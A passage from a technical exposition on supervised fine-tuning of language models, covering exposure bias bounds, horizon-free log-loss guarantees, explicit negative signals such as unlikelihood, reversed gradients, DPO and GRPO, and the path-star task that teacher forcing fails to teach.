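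where $q$ is the source of the data. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a single token. Minimising it on reference prefixes amounts to minimising the log-loss, so teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular loss.

This gives exposure bias a precise meaning. Let $\bar\ell$ be the average error per token on reference prefixes, and let $R_{\text{gen}}$ be the total error over $T$ tokens on prefixes that the model has generated. Arora and colleagues take over the bounds from imitation learning:

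$$T\,\bar\ell \;\le\; R_{\text{gen}} \;\le\; T^2\,\bar\ell$$

At the lower end, errors don't accumulate. They define the accumulated error due to exposure bias as the percentage by which $R_{\text{gen}}$ exceeds $T\bar\ell$. With an average error of 0.01 and 200 tokens, $R_{\text{gen}}$ can range from 2 to 400, and a value of 3 would mean an excess of 50%. They also measured the excess on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and that experiment is covered with the other measurements below.

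Neither end of the range is a strict bound for this loss. The upper end comes from a setting where the loss at each step is at most 1, but the logarithm of a ratio has no upper limit. The lower end can fail if the model's own prefixes are easier to continue than the reference prefixes. A model that writes only short, plain sentences might continue them almost perfectly and still do badly on the longer sentences in the references.

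By the chain rule, $T\bar\ell$, the sum of the divergences on reference prefixes, is also the divergence between the source's and the model's distributions over whole responses. If it is small, the model writes whole responses with nearly the same probabilities as the source, even though every token after the first follows a prefix the model wrote itself. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 then differs between the model and the source by at most $\sqrt{T\bar\ell/2}$. This bound is 10 percentage points when $T\bar\ell$ is 0.02, and it gives no information once $T\bar\ell$ reaches 2.

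### A guarantee without the horizon

Foster and colleagues prove that log-loss training can avoid compounding errors. Like SFT, their learner picks the policy in a class $\Pi$ with the lowest log-loss on $m$ reference responses. The main assumption is that $\Pi$ contains the policy that generated the data.

They measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$, which the earlier guarantee for single references also used. Here it compares the probabilities that two policies give to whole sequences of $T$ tokens. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions without overlap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is less convenient because it becomes infinite if the model gives probability zero to a single response that the source might write. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, maximum likelihood finds a policy with

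$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

The length $T$ doesn't appear, because each response counts as one observation, however many tokens it has.

The rest of the proof converts this distance into a loss of reward. The argument is simplest when the demonstrator always gives the same response to the same prompt. Suppose either the learner or the demonstrator writes the response, and the other proposes a token at every position. Let $\rho$ be the probability that their tokens differ at least once.

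1. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward. Otherwise the learner loses at most $R$, the largest possible total reward. With the demonstrator writing, the expected loss is therefore at most $R\rho$.
2. The value of $\rho$ is the same whichever of them writes. Until the first disagreement both would have produced the same prefix, and anything that happens afterwards has no effect on whether they have disagreed.
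3. The value of $\rho$ is at most $4D^2$.

Together these steps limit the loss to $4RD^2$, and a slightly more careful count gives

$$\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, this is 1.4%, whether answers have 20 tokens or 2,000. The exchange of writers in step 2 removes the compounding because it lets the proof move from reference prefixes to the model's own prefixes without the factor of $T$ that appears in the classical analysis.

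As in the earlier proof for single references, step 3 holds for text because $\rho$, the model's chance of writing anything but the reference, can't exceed $D^2$.

This is consistent with the power law. A model with a 1% chance of error at every token would still reproduce a 200-token reference only 13% of the time. The guarantee implies that log-loss training with enough data won't select such a model if the class contains a correct one. The error for the whole response is at most of order $\log|\Pi|/m$, so if the class stays the same, the error per token has to shrink as responses get longer.

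The classical analysis does not account for this because it uses only the average error rate per token. An average rate of 0.1% gives 0.2 errors per 200-token response. This could mean that every fifth response contains one error, a flaw that affects 20% of answers but that a few dozen references would almost certainly reveal. It could also mean that one response in a thousand contains 200 errors, a flaw that the training data might not reveal but that affects only 0.1% of answers. The classical bound assumes a flaw that is as hard to detect as the rare one and as damaging as the common one.

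The result depends on some further conditions:

- **The total reward has a fixed limit.** If every token can earn a point of its own, $R$ grows with the length. The loss then grows in proportion to the length, though still not to its square.
- **All positions share the same parameters,** as they do in a transformer. With separate parameters for each position, $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with the length.
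- **The demonstrator doesn't vary.** People phrase the same answer in different ways, and for such demonstrators the general guarantee is weaker. Quality may fall by up to $D$ instead of a multiple of $D^2$, which is 5.8 percentage points in the example with a million policies. This figure doesn't depend on the length either.

Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can improve on the guarantee for every class of policies, though such methods can still help with particular classes. In one of their constructions, the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, while the right second action is easy to learn. A learner that can consult the expert doesn't need to imitate the first action, because it can learn to correct for a wrong first action with its second.

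Their experiments used networks that imitated other networks of the same architecture, so the class contained the source. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps, and the shortfall relative to the expert stayed about the same or fell. In a text task, a small transformer had to close nested brackets in the right order, and its error rate rose with sequence length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer bracket strings may need a more complex network, and they found that a measure of the size of the expert's weights grew with length. This evidence is indirect, but the guarantee does have this limit, because a bound without $T$ can still get worse with length if longer tasks need a larger class.

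### When no model in the class is right

The weakest part of this defence is the assumption that the class contains the source. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, which Foster also co-wrote. They show that, even with unlimited data, log-loss training can pick a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the source is of order $d^2 T$, where $d^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the source and the best model in the class.

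An example adapted from their proof shows how. The demonstrator gives one fixed 200-token answer to each prompt, and the class contains only two models. Model A fails on a rare kind of prompt, where it gives every reference token a probability of 1/2. Model B gets the first token wrong 20% of the time on a common kind of prompt. Each model is perfect on all other prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
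|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts with the flaw | 0.1% | 14% |
| Log-loss on such a prompt | 200 × 0.69 ≈ 139 | 0.22 |
| Average log-loss over all prompts | 0.139 | 0.031 |
| Wrong answers over all prompts | 0.1% | 2.8% |

Training picks B, even though its answers are wrong 28 times as often as A's, because the log-loss of a failed answer adds up over its tokens while the failure counts as only one wrong answer. With 20-token answers, A's average loss would be only 0.014 and training would pick A.

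Model B's possible error rate grows in proportion to the length of the answer. With 100 tokens, B's flaw could affect up to 31% of prompts before its loss exceeded A's, and 6.2% of its answers would then be wrong. With 200 tokens, it could affect up to 62% of prompts, with 12.4% of answers wrong. Model A's error rate stays at 0.1% throughout. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that the factor is not much worse than $T$ if no model in the class gives any token a probability far below the source's. Without that condition, the factor can be arbitrarily large.

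Changing the loss on each token would not remove the problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that methods fitting the prediction at each position in turn can't avoid a factor of order $T$. In their construction, the demonstrator always writes the same secret string of bits. The rule for position $t$ has to contain a guess of the entire string, but the learner chooses that rule after seeing only the first $t$ bits. The model fails on one more prompt for each different guess its rules contain. The best model uses the correct string at every position and fails on one prompt. The learner has to change its guess at about every second position, so the number of prompts it fails on grows in proportion to $T$.

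Two features of the construction make this barrier less alarming. Failures are rare, since with 20 bits the best model fails on one of about a million prompts and the learner on about ten. Each position also has its own parameters, unlike in a transformer. The barrier applies to some methods that consult the expert during training, such as Forward, a forerunner of DAgger, but Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other such methods can do better.

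The data contains enough information to avoid the factor of $T$. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a method from statistics, the $\rho$-estimator, which compares each candidate model with every other. For each training response, it takes the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the whole response and converts it into a score between −1 and 1, so no response can count for more than 1, however long it is. In the example with two models, A's failures on rare prompts add about 0.001 to the score against A, and B's flaw on common prompts adds about 0.008 to the score against B, so the method picks A. In general, the squared distance of the chosen model is at most a constant times $d^2$, plus an error that vanishes with more data.

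This method is hard to run on a large model because the score of a response doesn't split into a sum over tokens, and the search has to consider a best rival for every candidate. Rohatgi and colleagues give evidence that the difficulty is fundamental. They study simple models that compute each token's score as a weighted sum of fixed features. Ordinary log-loss training is efficient for these models, but no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or even to a power of $\log T$, unless a problem called learning parity with noise is easier than cryptographers believe. That problem is to find which bits of an input determine whether a sum is odd or even, when some of the answers in the data are wrong. The result doesn't rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{T}$. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, they can reduce the factor to $T/K$ by learning blocks of $K$ tokens at once,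 but the computing time rises steeply with $K$.

### Where fine-tuned models stand

Strictly speaking, almost every fine-tuned model is misspecified, but the degree depends on who wrote the references. When they are filtered outputs of a closely related model, as many were in the second SFT stage of DeepSeek R1, the model class nearly contains the source, and compounding should be mild. When a much stronger model wrote them, the student may lack the capacity to match it. Human annotators also use information that isn't in the prompt, such as a web page they have just looked up. In these cases the horizon-free guarantee doesn't apply as stated.

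A factor of $T$ is possible but not necessarily likely. The earlier example allows only two models, each with a flaw, whereas a large network can usually learn to avoid both flaws. Foster and colleagues also recover a guarantee that doesn't depend on the horizon, even for misspecified classes, when closeness is measured by the chi-squared divergence, which is stricter. Being close in this sense requires roughly that the model never gives a response far less probability than the source does. Pretraining on varied text may help meet this condition, but nobody can check it for human references because the source's probabilities are unknown. All these results also assume that training finds a model with nearly the lowest loss in its class, which can fail for reasons unrelated to compounding, as a constructed task below shows.

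A deeper problem is that distances between whole responses count differences that don't matter to readers. Suppose a demonstrator alternates at random between "so" and "hence", and the model always writes "so". After 20 such words, the squared Hellinger distance is 1.998 out of a possible 2, although the model's answers may be just as good. If even the best model in the class is that far from the demonstrator, a bound of $d^2T$ gives no information about quality. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for language models, and list finding a better one as an open problem.

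## Theory: what the training loss can and cannot say about wrong answers

Distances between whole responses don't separate a harmless switch, such as "so" to "hence", from a switch like 13 to 15, and neither does the SFT loss. At each position, the loss depends only on the probability of the reference token. Suppose 11, 13, 17 and 19 are all correct answers, 15 is wrong, and the reference is 13. Two models both give 13 a probability of 0.30. The first spreads the other 0.70 over 11, 17 and 19, and the second puts all of it on 15. Both have a loss of 1.20, although the first is always right and the second is wrong 70% of the time.

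SFT provides an implicit negative signal because it lowers the scores of wrong answers, but only in proportion to their current probability. It lowers the scores of good answers other than the reference in the same way.

The total probability of the other answers must fall, but the probability of an individual one can rise. If the model gives 15 a probability of 97%, 11 a probability of 2% and the reference answer 13 only 1%, one step of the same size as in the earlier table lowers 15 to 89% and raises 13 to 6.5%. It also raises 11 to 4.7%, because the score of 15 falls much further than the score of 11. The implicit signal is therefore strong against a confident mistake.

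SFT has no explicit negative signal. A developer who knows that 15 is a bad answer cannot express this in the training data. Including 15 as a reference makes the model more likely to produce it. When 13 is the only reference, leaving 15 out does not distinguish it from 11, a good answer that is also missing.

### Wrong answers that resemble right ones

The pushes on scores describe one prefix in isolation. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, work out how a training step on one example $x$ changes the predictions on another, $x'$:

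$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ is the score gradient on the training example. The matrix $K$ measures how strongly the change carries over to $x'$ through the shared parameters, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, training on a 4 also raises the probability that the network classifies a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. Likewise, training a language model on one response raises the probability of similar responses, including wrong ones.

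Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 preferred responses from datasets that also contain a rejected response to each prompt, and tracked how likely the models were to produce several kinds of text. The rejected responses, which were not in the training data, became slightly more likely at first, then less likely. Random strings of words became less likely throughout. Preferred responses to other training prompts kept becoming more likely, which may explain why some fine-tuned models answer one question with material from the answer to another.

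Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B after SFT on correct answers to school science questions. Training made the correct answers more likely but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. The implicit signal thus seems weakest against the mistakes that are hardest to tell from good answers.

### Reversing the gradient

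The simplest explicit negative signal is the SFT update with its sign reversed. To mark 15 as wrong, training minimises $\log p_{15}$ instead of $-\log p_{15}$. In the original prime-number example, the score of 15 falls by 0.75, while the scores of 13, 11, 17 and 19 rise by their current probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. After one step, the probability of 15 has dropped from 0.25 to 0.11. The other probabilities don't all grow by the same factor. The probability of 13 rises by 28% to 0.38, while that of 19 rises by only 5%.

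The chance of a correct answer rises from 0.75 to 0.89, compared with 0.84 after the SFT step on 13, and no prime loses probability. But this example is unusually favourable because all the alternatives to 15 are correct, whereas in a real vocabulary nearly all the alternatives would be wrong.

The reversed loss, $\log p_{15}$, also has no minimum. It falls by another 4.6 each time the probability of 15 shrinks by a factor of 100. The downward push on the score of 15 is $1 - p_{15}$, which grows towards 1 as that probability approaches zero. The ordinary log-loss can't fall below zero, and its push on the scores shrinks as the model learns the reference. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimising the reversed loss on a fixed set of responses drives scores towards minus infinity and eventually makes the model's output degenerate.

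The reversed loss also does not specify a target. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes it hard to analyse what a model learns from it. If a model never answers 15, its loss is the same whether it always answers 13, always answers 14 or repeats a comma.

### Where the probability goes

When the loss contains no target answer, the probabilities the model already assigns determine which answers become more likely. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple softmax classifier that a reversed gradient step on a negative example always lowers that example's probability and always raises the probability of the most likely other answer. The probabilities of the remaining answers may rise or fall. When one answer is already much more likely than the rest, its probability can rise while all the others fall, which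 they call the squeezing effect. The effect is strongest when the negative example was already unlikely.

A model that usually gives the wrong answer 15 and almost never gives 21, which is also wrong, shows why. The last two columns show the effect of one reversed step on 15 or on 21.

| Answer | Correct? | Before | After pushing down 21 | After pushing down 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | no | 0.800 | 0.892 | 0.752 |
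| 13 | yes | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.127 |
| 11 | yes | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.073 |
| 17 | yes | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| 21 | no | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

Pushing down 21 nearly halves the chance of a correct answer, from 0.20 to 0.11. Although 21 already had almost no probability, the step lowers its score by 0.999 and raises the other scores by the same total. Most of that increase goes to 15, whose score rises by 0.80, while the score of 13 rises by only 0.10. The softmax then shifts probability from 13 to 15. Pushing down 15 instead raises the probability of every other answer. *e3* (2025) proves a related result, that a negative step on a very likely wrong answer increases the entropy of the distribution when all the alternatives are unlikely.

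The source of the negative examples therefore matters. If the model samples its own answers, 21 comes up once in a thousand tries, so the harmful update is rare. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the absence of the blow-up in on-policy training to this. A fixed dataset, however, may contain 21 in every pass. For this case, they propose multiplying each negative update by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when it was sampled, capped at 1. Once the response is ten times less likely, the update has a tenth of its original weight. They prove that the weight must be able to shrink to zero, because any minimum above zero leaves the objective unbounded.

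### Rewards of 0 and 1

Reinforcement learning can provide an explicit negative signal, but the reward alone doesn't guarantee it. The aim is to maximise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[R(y)]$. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The policy gradient is the average, over responses sampled from the model, of each response's reward times $\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the wrong responses contribute nothing. Each correct response contributes $\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the direction of an SFT step on that response. Sampling from the model, discarding the wrong responses and running SFT on the rest is therefore policy-gradient training, as long as the model draws new samples for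 each step.

Most algorithms subtract a baseline $b$, often the average reward of the batch, from each reward. Suppose the model from the original prime-number example produces one 13 and three 15s. The average reward is 1/4, so the 13 gets a weight of 3/4 and each 15 gets −1/4. The table shows the average push on each score.

| Answer | No baseline | Baseline of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (sampled once) | +0.175 | +0.188 |
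| 15 (sampled three times) | −0.063 | −0.188 |
| 11 | −0.050 | 0 |
| 17 | −0.038 | 0 |
| 19 | −0.025 | 0 |

Without the baseline, the update is an SFT step on 13 at a quarter of the usual size, and it pushes the other primes down too. With the baseline, the weights add up to zero, so the scores of the unsampled primes 11, 17 and 19 don't change, because the upward pushes from the negative samples cancel the downward pushes from the positive one. The baseline also triples the push on 15. The cancellation is exact only where all four samples share the same prefix, as they do at the first token.

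GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the rewards (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*). That gives about +1.73 for the correct sample and −0.58 for each wrong one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that with rewards of this kind, GRPO amounts to weighted supervised learning on responses labelled as positive or negative. If all four samples are wrong, all the weights are zero with or without the baseline, so the model learns nothing from them.

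A single batch makes the baseline look more important than it is. Over many fresh samples and with no baseline, the expected push on the score of answer $j$ is

$$p_j\,(R_j - \bar R)$$

where $R_j$ is the reward for that answer and $\bar R$ is the model's average reward. With an average of 0.75, this comes to −0.19 for 15 and +0.05 for 11. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sample leaves these expectations unchanged and only reduces the noise. So even training on correct samples alone can tell 11 from 15. The model produces both, but only the 11s survive the filter.

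SFT on fixed references lacks this mechanism because 11 is in the data only if someone writes it. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats SFT as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference and 0 for anything else, and *GFT* (2026) derives a similar equivalence. For one prompt, the expected reward is the probability $p$ of the reference. Since $p \ge 1 + \log p$, raising the log-probability raises a lower bound on the expected reward. But the reward is 0 for both 11 and 15.

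On fixed data, the baseline also changes what the model learns. Le Roux and colleagues show that a positive baseline pushes the model away from the distribution that produced the data, while a negative one pulls it back. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of −1 gives every wrong sample a weight of zero, which turns the method into SFT on the correct ones. This keeps training stable but wastes the computation spent on wrong samples, a serious drawback on hard problems where correct samples are rare.

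### Unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, add a penalty for an unwanted token $c$ to the ordinary log-loss:

$$-\log p_r - \alpha \log(1 - p_c)$$

The penalty can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero when $p_c$ does. It pushes the score of $c$ by $-\alpha p_c$, which shrinks as the token becomes less likely. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty would push an answer like 21 with a probability of 0.001 by −0.001 instead of −0.999, so the squeezing effect almost disappears.

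For the original example with 13 as the reference, 15 as the unwanted answer and $\alpha = 1$, the pushes are:

| Answer | SFT alone | With the penalty on 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | +0.70 | +0.80 |
| 15 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 11 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 17 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| 19 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

The penalty doubles the downward push on 15 and reduces the downward push on each of the other primes by a third. If 15 had a probability above 0.5, the net push on those primes would be upward.

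Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves, so they penalised tokens that had already occurred in the text. A second version of the loss penalised repeated phrases in the model's own continuations. Software can identify both kinds of repetition without a human judge. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem is harder to handle, because most of its tokens may be fine and marking it wrong doesn't show where the error is. Penalising every token also makes the sound steps less likely, unless correct responses containing the same steps offset this.

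### Direct preference optimisation

The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), known as DPO, learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. It compares the current model with a frozen copy from before training, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$m = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

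The margin $m$ measures how much further the model now favours $y^+$ over $y^-$ than the copy did, $\sigma(m) = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and $\beta$ is a constant. A gradient descent step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is an SFT step on the preferred response, and the second is a reversed SFT step on the rejected response. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, so pairs the model already separates well have less effect on training. According to the DPO paper, the model can degenerate without this weight.

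If 13 is preferred to 15, only the scores of these two answers change, because the updates to the other scores cancel as they did in the batch of four. Longer responses have different prefixes after the first token where they differ, so the updates no longer cancel exactly. The loss depends only on the margin. Suppose each response starts with a probability of 1%, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, although the preferred response is now half as likely.

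Ren and Sutherland observed this kind of decline when they trained on fixed pairs. Nearly all the responses they tracked lost probability, including the preferred ones, while the total log-probability of the tokens the model ranked highest rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The squeezing effect predicts this when people or other models wrote the rejected responses and the trained model assigns them low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis for models that process images and text, and finds that the weight $\sigma(-m)$ often fails to suppress the push from rejected answers that are too easy. Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both responses first, so that the rejected one is no longer unlikely when DPO begins.

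Wang and colleagues doubt that an analysis of single steps explains whole training runs. They split the gradient into its positive and negative parts and checked whether each part moved the model towards the responses it gave at the end of training. In DPO, the negative part did so only late in training and on prompts from a different dataset. In GRPO and PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, it mostly moved the model away from those responses, which they interpret as keeping other responses possible. Their objection limits the squeezing account to individual updates, but unlikely negative examples remain a risk because enough harmful updates can still ruin a model.

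### Turning verdicts into references

SFT can use negative feedback if developers rewrite it as ordinary training data. How much information this preserves depends on how they rewrite it.

If the model answers 15, an annotator can correct it by writing 13 as the new reference. The correction supplies a good answer, which the verdict "wrong" doesn't. But the new example is the same as any other example with the reference 13, so it doesn't record that 15 was wrong. Corrections also require someone who knows the answer, and according to the DPO paper, people often find it easier to compare responses than to write them.

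**Critiques.** The developer can instead leave the wrong answer, 15, in the prompt and train the model to reply that 15 is 3 × 5 and therefore not prime. This keeps all the information in the verdict, and the log-loss handles it well because "correct" and "incorrect" are now tokens to predict. But training directly changes the probability of the critique given the answer 15, not the probability of 15 given the question. A model could fit this data perfectly and still answer 15 first every time. That may be good enough if the model checks its work before giving a final answer. Otherwise, the first answer can change only through shared parameters or if the developer uses the critic to filter samples or assign rewards.

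**Quality labels.** A third option is to put "good" or "bad" in the prompt, train on all the responses, and ask for a good response when using the model. The log-loss is then a sum of two terms, one for each label. If the model is flexible enough to fit both, it learns the same distribution for "good" as it would from SFT on the good responses alone. The bad examples can help only indirectly, for example by teaching the model what good and bad responses have in common.

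The information about bad answers is still in the model, though, and comparing the two distributions recovers it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x, \text{good})}{p(y \mid x, \text{bad})} = \log \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x, y)} + \text{a term that is the same for all } y$$

so ranking answers by this difference ranks them by their odds of being good. Suppose 13 has a probability of 0.30 among good answers and 0.02 among bad ones, while 15 has 0.25 and 0.60. The good distribution hardly separates them, but the ratios are 15 and 0.42.

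Hamdan and Yuret built a system of this kind from two copies of a model, fine-tuned separately with the ordinary log-loss, one on correct answers and the other on wrong ones. On new questions, the copy trained on wrong answers gave plausible wrong answers more probability and correct ones less, although its fine-tuning data included no correct answers. The system scores each candidate by subtracting one copy's log-probability from the other's, so the negative sign is applied when the system chooses an answer, not during training. Hamdan and Yuret tested it only on multiple-choice questions, because the system can't easily generate text.

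## A constructed task that teacher forcing fails to teach

The theory so far mostly assumes that training finds a model with close to the lowest log-loss in its class. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle where training fails to do this. A constructed puzzle is poor evidence of how often a problem occurs in practice, but it makes the cause of a failure much easier to find. Every prompt in this puzzle has exactly one correct answer, so missing alternative answers can't explain a failure. The correct algorithm can be stated in one sentence, a short program can generate unlimited examples, and training and test examples come from the same distribution.

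### Finding a path in a star

The prompt describes a graph in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central start node and never meet again. The nodes have random numbers as names. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then names the start node and a goal, which is the last node on one of the paths. The answer is the sequence of nodes from start to goal. A small example comes from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*:

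$$9{\to}1,\;\; 10{\to}6,\;\; 8{\to}2,\;\; 2{\to}7,\;\; 1{\to}3,\;\; 4{\to}8,\;\; 4{\to}5,\;\; 5{\to}10,\;\; 4{\to}9$$

The start is 4 and the goal is 7. Three edges leave node 4, and nothing about them shows which one leads to 7. Working backwards from 7 involves no choices, because the only edge into 7 comes from 2, the only edge into 2 comes from 8, and the only edge into 8 comes from 4. Reversing this sequence gives the answer 4, 8, 2, 7.

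The task is difficult because the answer has to begin at the other end of the path. To write 8, the model must already have traced the path back from 7, all within a single prediction. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) describes this as a seemingly simple next-token prediction that requires looking ahead along the whole path. Frydenlund proves that a transformer of the kind used for language models can represent the solution, but this does not guarantee that training will find it.

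### How copying displaces planning

Teacher forcing splits the answer into separate predictions, each with the correct earlier nodes in the input:

| Path so far | Next node | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | trace the path back from 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | find the edge that starts at 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | find the edge that starts at 2 |

For the last two nodes, the model can look up the latest node in the edge list and copy its neighbour. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Transformers learn such lookups quickly, and the tokens for those two nodes then contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

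That leaves the first node after the start, where a model that can only copy edges has to guess among the three neighbours of 4. Its log-loss is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ on that node and close to zero on the others. On longer paths, the average loss can be low even though the model often fails. With two paths of 20 nodes each, such a model would have an average loss of about 0.03 per node and still get half of its answers wrong.

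The remaining loss on the first node could in principle teach the model to trace the path backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is very hard to learn because the feedback is all or nothing. The trace is a chain of lookups inside the network, and a chain with a single wrong lookup does no better than a guess. If the network could perform ten different operations at each step, a path of five nodes would require three lookups, and only one of the 1,000 possible chains would be right. A path of 20 nodes would require 18 lookups, and only one of $10^{18}$ chains would be right.

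This argument assumes the learner has to try the chains blindly, which gradient descent doesn't do. The correct chain also repeats one operation, so a model biased toward reusing operations would have only ten chains to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this exception. Their argument does explain why the other nodes could have been useful. Predicting 2 from the goal alone takes one backward lookup, and predicting 8 takes one more. A model that learned these predictions in turn would build up the full trace, but training doesn't push it to learn them when it can copy instead.

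### The experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples for each size of graph. They trained two from scratch: GPT-Mini, a small transformer, and Mamba, a recurrent model. The third, GPT-2 large, was already pretrained, so its training was SFT. The models fitted the training data perfectly on nearly all graph sizes, but on new graphs of the same size they did no better than guessing. With two paths, all three found the right one between 48% and 50% of the time. With five paths of five nodes each, they found it about 20% of the time.

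In a test for copying, the models received a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first node, which in the small example could be 9 instead of 8. On graphs with up to ten paths, the models followed that node's path at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. This confirms that they copy edges, but a model that knew the right path might also continue along a wrong one after being forced onto it.

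Two changes to the training are more informative. The first replaces every node in the reference prefix with the same dummy token and leaves the targets unchanged. The model has to predict 8, 2 and 7 from the prompt alone, so it can't use one node to find the next. It also answers new prompts without seeing the nodes it has already produced. The second change keeps ordinary teacher forcing but reverses the answer to 7, 2, 8, 4, so the model can find each node with a single lookup. The table gives the results for GPT-2 large. Its node count for each path includes the start.

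| Graph | Guessing | Ordinary training | Hidden prefix | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Hiding the prefix works only some of the time. It failed on the longest paths and on the graph with the most paths, apparently because the models couldn't fit the training data. GPT-Mini succeeded with it only on the smallest graph, and Mamba never did. But where it worked, the same network learned the task that teacher forcing had failed to teach it, from the same references in their original order. The nodes closest to the goal became accurate first, as one would expect if the model was learning to work backwards. Reversing the answer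 worked for all three models, except that GPT-Mini and Mamba failed on the graph with 20 paths.

The copying might push the network into a state from which it can't learn the first node, or it might only use up the training signal from the later nodes. To find out which, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first node. Its accuracy was still close to chance, at 50.2% for two short paths and 18.9% for five. Frydenlund got the same result with 2 million training examples, in 11 runs for each number of paths from two to five. The first node is therefore hard to learn even without copying, and the later nodes don't help.

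### A different problem from exposure bias

Exposure bias can't cause this failure, because the model already fails to pick the next node reliably when given only the prompt and the start node, exactly as in training. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct next node, GPT-Mini completed paths of up to 40 nodes almost perfectly, so errors hardly compounded. Frydenlund removed any mismatch between training and testing by supplying reference prefixes in the test as well, and ordinary training on shuffled edges still failed in every run.

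The usual remedies for exposure bias would therefore not fix this failure. DAgger's expert labels wouldn't help, because the training data already shows the right choice at the start node. Training the model on its own correct answers wouldn't obviously add anything either, because each prompt has only one correct path and the references already contain it.

A perfect checker at generation time wouldn't fix the model either, because the model hasn't learned a plan. If a model has learned a good plan but occasionally slips, a checker can catch the slip and let it try again. Here, with only two paths, the checker could reject the wrong one, but then the checker would have solved the problem by elimination. Elimination soon becomes impractical if the checker can only judge complete answers, because a problem with ten choices in a row, each among five options, has almost 10 million possible answers.

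### Changing what the model predicts

Later work found several other ways to make the model learn the trace. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trained a model to fill in missing tokens from the visible ones, and varied the share of missing tokens at random. It solved a two-path version of the task every time, while a model with ordinary left-to-right training solved it 50% of the time. Adding reversed copies of the sequences to ordinary training gave 49%. Reversal thus helps when the model also writes its answer backwards, but training on reversed copies didn't teach this model to look ahead when writing forwards.

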